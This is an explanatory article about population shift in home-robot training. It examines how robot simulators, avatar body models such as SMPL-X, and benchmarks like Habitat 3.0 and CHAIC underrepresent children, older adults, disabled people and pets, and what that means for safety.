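# Children, older adults, disabled people and pets in the simulated homes used to train robots

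## Who lives in real homes, and how a simulated home is populated

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial production. In a home, these include vacuuming, clearing the table and putting laundry away. Engineers train and test such robots partly in simulated houses, and they populate some of those houses with avatars (animated people or animals). Most of the human avatars have the body and walk of a healthy adult.

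Suppose a robot that practised in a house like that is now carrying laundry down a real hallway. A toddler runs out of a bedroom straight at the basket. Behind the toddler is a grandmother whose walker takes up most of the hallway, and she can't quickly back it up or swing it aside. A dog pushes past them both. In simulation, the robot met only adults who kept a steady pace and moved over a little as it came near. Only some of what it learned from them will still hold. This kind of mismatch between the people in a robot's training or tests and the people it later meets is called population shift.

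### How common these residents are

The family in the hallway is ordinary, at least in the United States. In the Census Bureau's household surveys from the early 2020s, roughly three in ten homes had someone under 18, and about as many had someone aged 65 or over. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that about one in eight adults has serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs. Estimates of pet ownership vary more between surveys, but most fall between six and seven in ten households, with dogs in about half of all homes and cats in about a third.

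These groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The shares of American homes with children, older residents and pets would total about 125 percent, because one household can appear in all three counts. The disability figure can't be included in that total because it counts adults, not households. More than four in ten homes have a dog, so at least that share has one or more of these residents. The actual share is surely a good deal higher, because many homes with a child or an older person have no dog.

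The categories are also rough for this purpose. "Under 18" groups toddlers with teenagers who walk much like adults, and many people over 65 walk well. "Serious difficulty walking" includes both someone who uses a wheelchair all day and someone who owns no mobility aid (a wheelchair, walker, cane or similar device) but dreads stairs.

Household counts probably understate how often a robot would meet these residents, since some people spend more time at home than others. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch announcement for a humanoid made by the American company 1X, describes owners who give the robot a list of chores, schedule them, and come back to a cleaner house. When the working adults are out, those still at home are likely to be pets, retired people, or small children with someone looking after them.

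Older people are also among the intended customers for robots. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids make beds and hand coffee to frail residents, but they say this will stay fiction without robot safety. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cites a 2025 review of 41 studies on robots in later life, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety.

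### Why robots practise in simulation

Training produces a policy, the learned rule by which a robot turns what it senses into actions. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the robot tries an action, a program scores the outcome, and the training software adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. A physical robot would be too slow for this, and it would damage itself and household objects. In simulation, a robot can fall on a simulated child without hurting anyone, and thousands of robots can run in parallel.

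In the release announcing full production at its factory in Hayward, California, 1X (2026) says it uses NVIDIA's Isaac Sim for photorealistic training environments and Isaac Lab to run reinforcement learning in parallel on graphics processors. This doesn't establish whether NEO, the company's robot, has ever encountered an avatar in training, because a robot can learn to walk or pick up a cup in a simulated room with nobody in it.

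Simulation is also only one of several sources of training. In a January release, 1X (2026) described a model that learns from internet-scale video and that the company then fine-tunes on robot data. In one demonstration, NEO brushed a person's hair. Internet video contains toddlers and dogs, so a robot trained on it may recognise them even if its simulator had none. But there can be very little footage of a 30-kilogram humanoid walking up to a toddler or a dog, and practising this in real life is dangerous. Simulation remains the obvious place to practise it, as long as the simulated home includes them.

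Social navigation means moving among people without hitting, blocking or alarming them. To do this safely, a robot needs a safety margin, which is the spare distance, time or force it keeps between normal operation and harm. At its listed walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, NEO uses up 0.7 metres of its spare distance if it notices someone half a second late, and a toddler running toward it uses up more. A margin that is large enough for an adult who stops and waits can therefore be too small for a running child.

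### The three layers of an avatar

An avatar has a body, a way of moving, and a rule for where it goes. Developers can build or replace each separately, and each affects a different part of what the robot learns.

An avatar's body is a surface of small flat shapes, usually triangles, stretched over a skeleton of joints. An artist can sculpt it, or it can be generated by a body model, a mathematical description that turns a few numbers into a three-dimensional body. The robot's simulated cameras capture this surface. For collisions, many simulators use much coarser shapes, such as an upright cylinder or a few capsules, because calculating contact between detailed surfaces takes a lot of computing. An avatar may therefore look like a woman with a walker while the physics software represents her as a cylinder with no walker. A robot trained with this avatar could learn what a walker looks like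 without learning that its foot can catch on one.

A simulator stores an avatar's movement as a set of joint angles for each instant. Much of this data comes from motion capture, in which a system records an actor's joint movements in a studio and software replays them on the avatar's skeleton. The simulator loops a clip to make the avatar walk for longer than the actor did, and blends one clip into another to change the avatar's direction. The recording preserves the actor's way of moving, so a child-sized avatar that replays an adult's walk has an adult's balance and rhythm.

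The third layer is the rule, which typically gives the avatar a destination, plans a route around the furniture, and corrects speed and direction as others come near. Many simulators make these corrections by reciprocal avoidance, which assumes that each party does part of the work of avoiding a collision. If a robot and an avatar need 60 centimetres of sideways room to pass and each moves aside by 30, the robot can learn from practice that 30 is enough. When it meets someone who doesn't move aside, because she is two years old or her walker is against the wall, it ends up 30 centimetres short.

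Because the layers are separate, a simulator can represent a child or an older adult in one layer but not in the others. The body is usually the easiest layer to change. A wheelchair user needs a body that includes the chair, a way of moving other than walking, and a rule that excludes sidestepping. A cat needs a different skeleton, and its route through a room has little to do with crossing it efficiently.

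A simulator's avatar library is the set of ready-made bodies and movements from which it draws its avatars. The simulated population is the mix of avatars that a robot meets, including how often it meets each kind. A library may contain a well-made toddler avatar, but if the robot meets it in only one encounter out of ten thousand, handling it badly will barely change the score used to train the robot.

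### What the makers of home robots promise

1X addresses safety mostly through the design of the robot's body. According to the product page, 1X's *NEO*, the robot is 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighs 66 pounds, with a soft polymer lattice around its hardware and covers that keep its joints from pinching. Motors move the limbs through tendons, with low inertia. Jang and colleagues call the robot "uniquely safe and compliant around people", where compliant means that it yields when pushed. 1X does not mention children, older people or pets in its lists of features and hardware.

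That omission matters less for padding than it would for software, because padding softens a bump into a toddler whether or not the robot recognises one. But the padded robot still weighs thirty kilograms, which matters if it falls on a small child, and a nudge that a healthy adult would hardly notice could topple someone leaning on a walker. The product page gives one injury figure, a Head Injury Criterion below 250. The criterion combines how sharply a blow accelerates the head with how long the acceleration lasts. 1X doesn't state the speed of the blow or the size of the head, and the same blow accelerates a small head more than a large one.

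Figure, another American maker of humanoids, takes a similar approach with its third-generation robot, Figure 03. The company put foam where the robot might pinch someone, replaced hard machined outer parts with soft textiles, cut the robot's mass by 9 percent from the previous model, and added several layers of battery protection. Its announcement refers to "people in their daily environments" but doesn't mention any particular kind of resident. In 2025 Figure also promised to test how well its robots detect people and four-legged pets, which is more relevant to the situation in the hallway than foam is.

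The results that Figure published in September 2026 measure task completion, not safety around residents. Market Business News reports that Figure's robots completed 56 percent of trials in 30 homes where they had not trained, tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9 percent. That is a large gain in coping with unfamiliar homes. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, but under that criterion a robot could step on a dog's tail on its way to make the bed and still succeed.

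Very little evidence from customers' homes is available to fill the gap. In April 2026, 1X was sending NEO robots from its new factory to its research laboratory and to internal home testing, and it planned to make the first customer shipments later that year. That autumn, Market Business News still described NEO as open for pre-order, and SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on the robot, put deliveries outside the United States in 2027 at the earliest. Humanoids of any make are rare in homes. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* quotes a Barclays estimate that 15,000 were deployed worldwide in 2025, 90 percent of them in industrial settings, which leaves about 1,500 for everything else.

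A person also does some of the work that a buyer might credit to the robot. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO in 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). SMARTmania describes an early press trial in which a human operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement; the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. The product still includes remote experts for chores that NEO can't do on its own. The expert sees through wide-angle cameras at about the eye level of a standing adult, so a crawling baby or a cat near the robot's feet will be low in the picture. 1X also promises to blur people in the picture, which protects their privacy but presumably makes it harder for the operator to tell how steady someone is on their feet.

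### What the published conditions of use require

Explicit rules about children and pets are easy to find for robot vacuums, which are much simpler machines. ManualsLib's *Safety Information* allows use by children from the age of eight and by people with physical, sensory or intellectual impairments, under the supervision of a parent or guardian. Owners must also keep children and pets at a safe distance while the vacuum is running. manuals.online's *Safety Instructions*, for a Dreame vacuum, has almost the same wording, so this looks like standard text. It fits real households poorly. Read literally, it would require a wheelchair user who lives alone to have a guardian present to clean the floor. A cat can't follow the distance rule, and the text doesn't specify what distance is safe.

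Conditions of sale for larger robots vary widely. When Boston Dynamics began selling Spot, its four-legged robot, its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) stated that the machine was not intended for use in homes or near children. By contrast, 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict NEO to personal, domestic use and contain no age limit or supervision rule, though such rules may well appear in a manual or in the separate Terms of Sale, which buyers see only when they purchase. SMARTmania reports that NEO will not cook at first and that owners can mark places where it may not go. A forbidden zone works well for a staircase or a nursery at nap time, but it is less help with a toddler who moves around the home. Formal standards do not yet make up for these differences in sale conditions. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and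 found that the uptake of key safety standards lags behind the technology.

Tau Robotics, which rents out humanoid cleaners in San Francisco, has the most concrete conditions, perhaps because its robots are already in people's homes. It opened a pilot to 1,000 households in July 2026, at $30 an hour. Its terms require an adult to be at home for the entire visit, allow anyone present to stop it, and let the household close off rooms or corners, according to The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026). PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that the robots do no task that involves medication, though this is one of the chores an older customer might most want help with.

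Tau keeps residents safe mainly by keeping them away from the robot. Its chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that remote technicians watch for people getting too close and can put the robot into a safety mode, in which it lies down on the floor. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in the same report that "you wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," because humanoids are heavy, they fall, and they may thrash about while trying to get up.

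Tau also trains its AI on the recordings from these visits, which will include some of the residents that simulators lack. But the pilot households agreed to continuous filming and had an adult free to stay in, and bedrooms and bathrooms are off limits unless the customer opts in, so a grandparent who spends most of the day in bed would seldom appear. If the technicians do their job, the recordings will also contain few close encounters with anyone. Koch expects to phase the technicians out around 2028 or 2029, after which the policy will have to detect toddlers without their help.

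## Which people and animals home simulators contain

Most simulators that researchers use for home robots have only ordinary walking adults, or no people. One from 2024 has a child, a wheelchair user and a person with very little strength, and two others model disabled people receiving care. Pets are less common than any of these.

### Habitat 3.0 and its twelve bodies

Meta's Habitat 3.0 is a simulator for robots that share a home with a person. In *Habitat 3.0*, Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) describe how they built its avatars and trained robots to follow them. Their account shows how practical reasons alone can limit the range of people a simulator includes.

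The bodies come from SMPL-X, a body model with ten numbers for shape. Puig and colleagues stored twelve bodies (four male, four female and four neutral) rather than drawing new numbers to create a different person for every practice run. They did this because computing a body's surface afresh for each pose would have slowed training. Learning to follow a person already took about 200 million simulated steps, or roughly four days on four graphics processors. With the stored bodies, a simulation of one robot and one avatar runs at 1,190 frames per second, close to the 1,345 for two robots.

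All twelve avatars walk the same way, whatever their weight, and none of them shuffles or pauses to balance before a turn. A planner finds the shortest route to a randomly chosen point and breaks it into straight stretches. The avatar's walk is a single cycle, one step with each foot, which the developers cut from a motion-capture recording and replay until the next corner. There the avatar turns on the spot as a rigid figure and walks on. The avatar and the robot have the same top speed of 2.5 metres per second, a jogging pace.

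In Habitat's version of social navigation, the robot has to find the avatar and then follow it at a distance of 1 to 2 metres. The reward at each step depends on *d*, the walking distance between them in metres:

- If *d* is more than 2, the robot earns the distance by which it has come closer since the last step.
- If *d* is more than 1 but no more than 2, it earns 2 points.
- If *d* is 1 or less, it earns the distance by which it has backed away.

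The robot can earn up to 3 more points per step for facing the avatar when it is within 3 metres of it. It loses 0.1 points each step, so the most it can earn per step is 4.9 points. It also gets a 10-point bonus for keeping its distance and facing the avatar for at least 400 steps.

In this formula, a collision ends the episode, so the robot loses the points it would have earned in the remaining steps, but there is no separate penalty. This discourages all collisions equally, whether the robot brushes a healthy adult's arm or knocks over someone with poor balance. The 1-metre threshold is also the same for everyone. Because *d* is measured from the robot's position to the avatar's position, a walker held out in front of a person would not reduce it.

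Puig and colleagues report that the trained robot found the avatar in 97 percent of test episodes, but 51 percent of episodes ended in a collision, even though the avatar was so predictable. A hand-written program with a map of the house always found the avatar and collided in 52 percent of episodes. The simulator gave both of them the avatar's location at all times, which is help a real robot would lack. These collision rates are a poor guide to how often a robot would hit someone in a real hallway, because following a person closely through furnished rooms for up to 1,500 steps is harder than passing them once. They do show that following the twelve easy avatars was not too easy a test.

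Habitat also lets real people steer the avatars with a keyboard or a virtual-reality headset, and 30 volunteers did so in a tidying task. The avatars did not reflect the volunteers' own bodies, so a volunteer who used a wheelchair would still have appeared to the robot as someone walking.

### What other simulators contain

Later simulators changed different parts of this design. *SONG* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a stock of 500 photorealistic pedestrians. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a home whose residents cook, sleep and sometimes collapse. *Demonstrating Arena 5.0* (Shcherbyna, Kästner and colleagues, 2026) adds scenarios in which people do unexpected things around a robot. The last two take their people from NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, and the current manual for placing people there is NVIDIA's *Actor Simulation and Synthetic Data Generation*. People's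 physical abilities vary most in an older simulator, CHAIC, which limits their reach and strength (Du, Lyu and colleagues, *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation*, 2024).

| Simulator and date | People | How they move | Children, mobility aids, animals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGibson (2021) | 3 figures | Glide as rigid bodies, without animation | None described | Puig and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
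| Habitat 3.0 (2023) | 12 bodies | One looped walking cycle, turns on the spot | None described | Puig and colleagues |
| HabiCrowd (2023) | 40 figures | Glide without animation | None described | Huang and colleagues |
| Social-HM3D (2024) | 12 bodies | Replayed motion capture | None described | Huang and colleagues |
| CHAIC (2024) | One unrestricted person and four with physical limits | Hand-written rules for finding and carrying objects | Two child characters, a wheelchair, a bicycle; no animals described | Du and colleagues |
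| SONG (July 2026) | 500 avatars | Software generates a walk to fit each route and activity | None described | Huang and colleagues |
| Arena 5.0 (October 2026) | Isaac Sim characters | Animation changes with the person's behaviour | Scenario with children in a warehouse; no aids or animals described | Shcherbyna and colleagues |
| HomeLoop (November 2026) | 10 Isaac Sim characters | Scripted activities, including a fall | None described | ElMallah and colleagues |
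| Isaac Sim's actor tool (version 6.0 onward, 2026) | Human characters | Routines that events can interrupt | None described | NVIDIA |

"None described" is a weaker claim than "none", because a library may hold figures that its paper or manual doesn't mention. A developer can usually import others too. But a research team in a hurry will use what comes with the simulator, so the default figures matter.

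The number of simulated buildings has grown faster than the number of simulated people in them. Habitat 3.0 had 59 scenes. Social-HM3D, which extends Habitat, has 844 scenes scanned from real buildings, but Huang and colleagues still count 12 avatars in it. HabiCrowd has more people but doesn't animate them, so a robot trained there never sees their legs move. *CoNav* (2024), a benchmark for robots that navigate together with people, offers more varied humanoids with more realistic behaviour.

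SONG increased the number of people the most. Of its 500 avatars, 195 are reconstructions of real people recorded in everyday clothes, and each took about six hours of computing. For the other 305, an image generator made pictures, and a second program turned each one into an animated body in about two minutes. A language model then gives each pedestrian a purpose, such as going from a reception desk to a workstation, and other software plans the route and generates the walk. Huang and colleagues describe the avatars as diverse in appearance. That may include differences in age, but avatars with different faces and clothes could still all have about the same height and fitness.

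SONG's pedestrians follow fixed routes and ignore the robot, which happens to suit the missing groups because the robot has to do all of the avoiding. A robot also fails the episode if it touches a pedestrian even once, which is a stricter rule than Habitat's. Existing navigation methods succeeded in fewer than 22 percent of easy episodes and almost none of the hard ones. They often failed even when there were no pedestrians, so part of their trouble is getting through a room.

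Two older simulators matter mostly as predecessors of later ones. VirtualHome has avatars that carry out household activities, but Puig and colleagues note that it has no robots. SEAN has both avatars and robots, but in only three scenes. According to the survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), SEAN's second version measures how efficiently the robot travels, how long it stands still, how many tasks it completes and how often it collides.

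### Isaac Sim's cast

1X uses Isaac Sim for NEO's training environments, and other simulators borrow its characters. A developer writes a configuration file that divides the simulated population into named groups. Each group can have its own routine, from which a character picks activities at random according to their weights. Events can interrupt the routine, and the character resumes it afterwards. The behaviours can include a range of speeds, so a developer could create a group of slow walkers in a few lines.

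It is much harder to give those slow walkers suitable bodies. The current edition of NVIDIA's *Prop Assets* shows four characters: two police officers, a doctor and a construction worker. In the edition for version 5.0, the characters' file names include "adult", though NVIDIA says that these are only a few of the characters available. Shcherbyna and colleagues, who have worked with the full collection, write that it covers "a diverse range of ages and roles", but their examples are office workers and construction workers. Both accounts could be true if the range runs from young adults to older ones, or if the collection includes children that NVIDIA doesn't display. Either way, a developer who wants a character such as a grandmother with a walker probably has to find or make one.

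NVIDIA's actor tool supports only human characters and two robot models, so a developer who wanted a dog would have to build it outside the system. This is understandable, since NVIDIA presents the tool as useful for retail, manufacturing and logistics, where toddlers and cats are rare. *People Simulation*, NVIDIA's manual for an older tool, now urges developers to move to the newer one. NVIDIA recently redesigned the newer tool as well, and gave four reasons, including a simpler workflow and better error messages, but none was to add more kinds of people or animals.

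HomeLoop, a benchmark of 20 tasks, uses these characters in an actual home. Most of the tasks begin with an ambiguous alarm. For example, when a resident's smartwatch reports a fall, the resident may have collapsed or may be asleep in bed, and the AI model controlling the robot must check which before calling emergency services. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra handled both cases correctly in both runs. Google's Gemma 4 failed the case with the real fall both times.

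ElMallah and colleagues justify the fall tasks by noting that more than one in four people aged 65 or over fall each year. But the person who falls is drawn from the same ten characters as the delivery person and the burglar. None of the nine activities listed for these characters, which range from desk work to burglary, involves a mobility aid or a pet.

HomeLoop also specifies little about how a robot should move around the fallen person. Software slides the robot along a planned route without simulating its balance or momentum, and plans a new route if someone is in the way. The main failure categories cover forbidden and missed interventions, missing evidence or messages, and objects or household devices left in the wrong state, but not a robot coming too close to a person.

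### Household tasks without a household

Many benchmarks for household robots don't score anything about residents. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) points out that BEHAVIOR-1K and RoboCasa, two large collections of chores in simulated homes and kitchens, count a task as a success whenever the robot reaches the goal. As in Figure's home trials, harm to a bystander wouldn't change the score.

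Balaji and colleagues wanted to correct a similar failure to account for broken objects. Their software gives every object, and the robot itself, a health value that starts at 100 and falls with damage. It uses contact forces to estimate the load that impacts and squeezing put on each part of an object. The object loses health only when the load exceeds a threshold, and the loss is proportional to the excess. Fragile objects have lower thresholds and lose health faster. Heat, cold and spilled liquids follow similar rules. The 32 tasks include shortcuts that reach the goal but cause damage, so a careful robot can score better than a careless one.

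This scheme gives residents no health value. It sets a threshold at which an egg starts to break, but none for injury to a child's fingers. The same formula could in principle cover fingers, but someone would have to supply the thresholds, which would have to differ between toddlers and adults. Until then, a robot trained with this software could learn to handle a wine bottle gently without learning to be gentle with the person holding it.

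### One walking rule for everyone

Pedestrian simulators are built to reproduce how people move, and some come from the study of crowds in airports and railway stations. Kaur, Liu and Shi (2022) reviewed the field in *Simulators for Mobile Social Robots* and found that every pedestrian simulator except one applied a single fixed mathematical model to everybody in the scene. A common choice is the social force model, which treats a walking person as if forces acted on them. One force pulls the person toward their destination, and others push them away from walls and other people.

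Kaur and colleagues object that people behave differently depending on age, gender and culture, so one model can't represent everyone in a hospital or a hotel. They also want simulators to include people with wheelchairs and canes. Their criticism applies even more to homes, where a robot may meet the same three or four people every day. Errors about individuals can average out in a crowd, but not in a home where an 85-year-old woman lives alone.

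The code of pedsim_ros, a package that connects a social force simulator to common robot software, has agent types for children and elders as well as adults. Kaur and colleagues, who tested the package, report that it supports only one mathematical model for pedestrians. An agent's type can therefore change the numbers that go into the model, such as a person's preferred speed or how strongly others repel them, but it can't add a different way of moving. In the package's three-dimensional view, Kaur and colleagues saw people displayed as tall boxes.

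SocNavBench is the exception in their review. It replays the recorded paths of real pedestrians and shows them as human figures of different sizes and shapes, so it contains whatever variety was recorded. But the recordings come from public places, where people walk, run, cross paths and form groups, so they won't include a baby crawling under a table. The simulated pedestrians also can't respond to the robot, because it wasn't there when their paths were recorded.

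In 2022, Kaur and colleagues found no simulator in which people changed their behaviour because a robot was present. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* lists human reactions as the main thing that the newer simulator HuNavSim models. HuNavSim would be a useful base for simulating children, who are more likely than adults to walk up to a robot and grab it.

### People with physical limits

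CHAIC is the clearest exception to the pattern of simulating healthy adults. Du and colleagues designed it because they believed the people who most need robots' help were missing from the simulators used to develop robots. In each task, a simulated person tries to collect objects and take them to a goal. A robotic helper has to work out, only by watching, what the person wants and what they can't do, and then help them.

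Each person has a reaching range and a strength limit. The child is 1.2 metres tall and can reach objects up to 1.5 metres above the floor. The wheelchair user can reach objects between 0.25 and 1.5 metres above the floor, but not objects on the floor itself, and furniture can block the way. The frail person has one sixth of normal strength. A fourth character pushes a bicycle, moves slowly and has to park the bicycle before picking anything up. A child accompanies this character and may run away, causing an emergency.

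People sometimes succeed at tasks beyond their limits. The chance of success is exp(−δ/α)/β, where δ is the amount by which the task exceeds the limit, and α and β are constants. If α were 10 centimetres, for example, each extra 10 centimetres out of reach would make a person about 2.7 times less likely to get an object. If the object is also too heavy, the simulator multiplies the two chances. This is more realistic than a hard cut-off, since a child on tiptoe sometimes does reach a jar. It also lets the helper infer a limit it can't see directly when a person keeps trying and failing.

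Du and colleagues tested several helpers on eight tasks, with 12 test episodes for each. The helpers had trouble working out what their partner was doing from camera images alone. Those that used a large language model to decide what to do next were competitive. Poor perception is thus the best-known contributor to failure here, because a helper has to detect that someone reached for a shelf and missed before it can plan around that.

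These characters represent less of home life than readers might expect from their names. The child is 1.2 metres tall, the height of a typical seven-year-old rather than a toddler. The runaway child appears in an outdoor shopping task. The frail person also appears only outdoors, loading furniture onto a truck, and is simulated as weak at lifting but not as having poor balance or an unsteady walk. The wheelchair user is the most relevant to a hallway, because in one of the indoor tasks there are obstacles between rooms that the helper can clear.

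Two other simulators model disability in more detail. Assistive Gym, which Georgia Tech researchers released in 2020, simulates robots that feed, bathe or dress a person, or scratch an itch. The simulated person can have a tremor, weak muscles or limited joint movement. RCareWorld, from 2022, includes avatars with several kinds of disability, caregivers, and homes that vary in accessibility. Both are valuable for developing care robots, which are meant to touch people and must do so gently.

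### Helping someone and passing them safely

Helping a person is a different skill from getting past them. In Assistive Gym, the person sits or lies still while the robot works. The wheelchair is just a seat, so a robot can learn to bring a spoon to the user's mouth without ever having to avoid a wheelchair moving through a doorway. The people in CHAIC do move around, but its main measure is the share of target objects that the person and the helper deliver together. A helper that hit the wheelchair while fetching an apple would lose nothing on that measure if the apple was still delivered.

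A robot carrying laundry down a hallway must avoid harming a toddler or grandmother there, even though its task isn't to help them. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, recognise that people with different abilities may need different accommodations from a passing robot. To test whether a robot makes these accommodations, a simulator would need people with different abilities who move through the same space as the robot, and a score that gets worse when the robot hits or crowds them.

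Arena 5.0, by Shcherbyna and colleagues, comes closest to simulating children in a home. Developers can use it to generate scenes in which people run toward the robot, play with it or stand in its way, as two-year-olds often do. These scenes directly test how a robot moves near people. One of the paper's examples puts children in a warehouse, but Arena can also generate residential floor plans.

Its published benchmark does not include homes. Shcherbyna and colleagues ran a range of navigation programs in hospitals, offices and warehouses, at four levels of difficulty, with 15 runs in each world, and averaged the results. An average over all runs in a warehouse can't show whether a robot that copes well with workers copes badly with children.

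Arena also depends on existing animations, which limit how well it can show a child running at the robot. Shcherbyna and colleagues call this a limitation because creating new movements takes specialist skill in 3D modelling, and they plan to use more motion capture instead.

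## Why avatar bodies are shaped like healthy adults

Habitat 3.0's avatars look like healthy adults because SMPL-X, the body model behind them, learned the range of human shapes from about 3,800 scans of adults standing straight. Its shape parameters can make a body taller, shorter, thinner or heavier, but they can't produce a believable two-year-old and don't represent wheelchairs.

### How SMPL-X makes a body

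Pavlakos, Choutas and colleagues (2019), in *Expressive Body Capture*, designed SMPL-X to work out a person's pose, hands and face from a single photograph. A simulator uses it the other way round, to turn numbers into a body. The body is a mesh of 10,475 surface points with 54 joints inside. In slightly simplified notation, two formulas produce it:

T = A + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + … + β₁₀S₁₀ + E(ψ) + P(θ)

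M = W(T, J(β), θ, w)

- A is the average body, meaning the position of every surface point on an average adult in a neutral pose.
- S₁ to S₁₀ are directions of variation. Each lists how far, and which way, every point moves when a body changes in one particular manner, such as growing a bigger belly.
- β₁ to β₁₀ are the shape numbers. They set how much of each direction to add, and if all ten are zero the result is the average body.
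- E(ψ) adds small shifts for a facial expression, which the numbers ψ describe.
- θ is the set of joint rotations, and P(θ) corrects the surface for them, for example where flesh bunches up inside a bent elbow.
- T is the person's own surface before any limb has moved.
- J(β) gives the positions of the joints, which depend on the shape because a tall person's knees are higher.
- W swings the surface around the joints, and the weights w set how closely each point follows each bone.
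- M is the finished body.

If the top of the average head is 170 cm above the floor and one unit of S₁ raises it by 7 cm, setting β₁ to −2 and leaving the other shape numbers at zero lowers it to 156 cm. Every other point on the body also shifts by −2 times its own entry in S₁.

Only ten of the body model's 119 numbers set body shape, and the rest set the pose, hands and facial expression. Habitat's stored bodies were made by choosing those ten numbers at random. Puig and colleagues note that the stored bodies no longer get the model's pose corrections, so their skin looks slightly less natural at the joints.

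### Who stood in the scanner

To learn how bodies vary, Pavlakos and colleagues first fitted the same mesh to every scan, so that each point on the mesh marks the same body part on every person, such as the left kneecap. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the direction in which these bodies differ most, then the next most important, and so on. The method can only find differences that exist among the people scanned.

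Those people came from CAESAR, a survey that the US Air Force ran with car, aerospace and clothing companies around 2000. According to *Learning and Tracking the 3D Body Shape of Freely Moving Infants* (Hesse, Pujades and colleagues, 2018), SMPL, the model that SMPL-X extends, used data from 1,700 of the survey's men and 2,100 of its women. To get a variety of people, the organisers chose the United States for its diversity, the Netherlands because it has the tallest population in NATO, and Italy because it has one of the shortest.

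The CAESAR survey of body measurements focused on adults of working age. *Civilian American and European Surface Anthropometry Resource (CAESAR) Final Report, Volume I* (Robinette, Blackwell and colleagues, 2002) lists three age groups: 18 to 29, 30 to 44, and 45 to 65. Of the 4,431 people in the final count, five were over 65.

Robinette and colleagues describe no rule against disabled volunteers, but the procedure would have discouraged many of them. Volunteers changed into tight shorts and walked between three stations, spending about 20 minutes at each (Blackwell, Robinette and colleagues, 2002, *Civilian American and European Surface Anthropometry Resource (CAESAR), Final Report, Volume II*). The questionnaire covered fitness, income and the model of the volunteer's car, but the list of recorded variables has no entry for a disability or a mobility aid, so the number of disabled participants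 is unknown. There may have been a few, since the staff kept a log of conditions that caused unusual postures.

For the standing scan, volunteers put their feet on printed outlines. Staff told them to stand up straight and look ahead, and used a 20-centimetre rod to set the gap between their hands and hips. Nextgov's *Air Force's CAESAR finds the perfect fit* (1998) reported that each scan took about 17 seconds. CAESAR also scanned everyone twice on a stool, but SMPL-X's shape directions come from standing bodies.

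Similar scans of children are scarce, partly because a toddler would not hold that pose for 17 seconds. Hesse and colleagues also cite the cost of scanners and stricter privacy rules for infants. Measurements taken by hand are much easier to find. Snyder and Schneider (1977) compiled them for designers of safe products in *Anthropometry of Infants, Children, and Youths to Age 18*. But they give only lengths and circumferences, and a body model needs whole surfaces.

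### A man shrunk to the height of a toddler

The median two-year-old boy is 87 cm tall, according to the World Health Organization's growth standards. That is about ten standard deviations below the average height of American women in the CAESAR body scans, so random sampling will never produce it. A developer could set an extreme shape value by hand, but this would only exaggerate the differences between short and tall adults.

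The obvious alternative is shrinking the whole adult body. The adult column below uses averages for American men from *CAESAR* (Harrison and Robinette, 2002). The child's height and head circumference are WHO medians for two-year-old boys. The child's sitting height comes from *UFC 4-740-14*, an American design manual for child-care centres, which lists 53.8 cm for a child of 12.6 kg, about the weight of a two-year-old.

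| Measurement (cm) | Average man | Same man shrunk | Two-year-old boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 176.7 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| Sitting height (head and trunk) | 92.1 | 45.4 | 53.8 |
| Remaining height (roughly the legs) | 84.6 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Head circumference | 57.7 | 28.5 | 48.3 |

The shrunken man's legs are about 8 cm too long and his trunk is too short. His head is even further from a real two-year-old's. It is 28.5 cm around, which is 20 cm too small and less than a newborn's, and it has only about a fifth of the volume. The leg figure is approximate because the child's two heights come from different groups of children, but no plausible correction would close the gap in head size. A robot that practised with this figure would train on a head that is far too small, and the head is the part of a toddler it most needs to avoid hitting.

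### Adding infants to the model

Hesse and colleagues built the first repair, SMIL, to capture how babies move, because doctors can detect early signs of cerebral palsy from those movements. They placed a Kinect depth camera a metre above an examination table in a children's hospital and made 37 recordings of infants, a little over two hours in all. To get an initial model they could fit to the recordings, they replaced SMPL's adult template with a baby made in MakeHuman, a free character design program. They then computed new shape directions from the recorded infants.

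The finished model matched the recordings to within 2.5 mm on average. The infants were 9 to 18 weeks old, counted from their due dates, and lay on their backs, so the camera seldom saw that side of them. In a further test on infants aged 21 to 36 weeks, the average error rose only to 2.8 mm. This is good evidence that the model fits babies up to about eight months old, but none of them was walking yet.

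Patel, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *AGORA*, needed older children. AGORA is a collection of realistic computer-made images for training and testing software that estimates people's poses, and its 4,240 purchased scans include 257 of children. SMPL-X gave distorted bodies when the team fitted it to those 257, and a scaled-down adult looked unnatural. They got better results by mixing two average bodies:

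T = αT_A + (1 − α)T_C

Here T_A is the average adult body from SMPL-X, and T_C is the average infant body from SMIL. An α of 0 gives an infant, 1 gives an adult, and values in between represent children. *Age-Inclusive 3D Human Mesh Recovery for Action-Preserving Data Anonymization* (2025) treats α as an eleventh shape parameter, so a simulator that already samples ten would need very little change.

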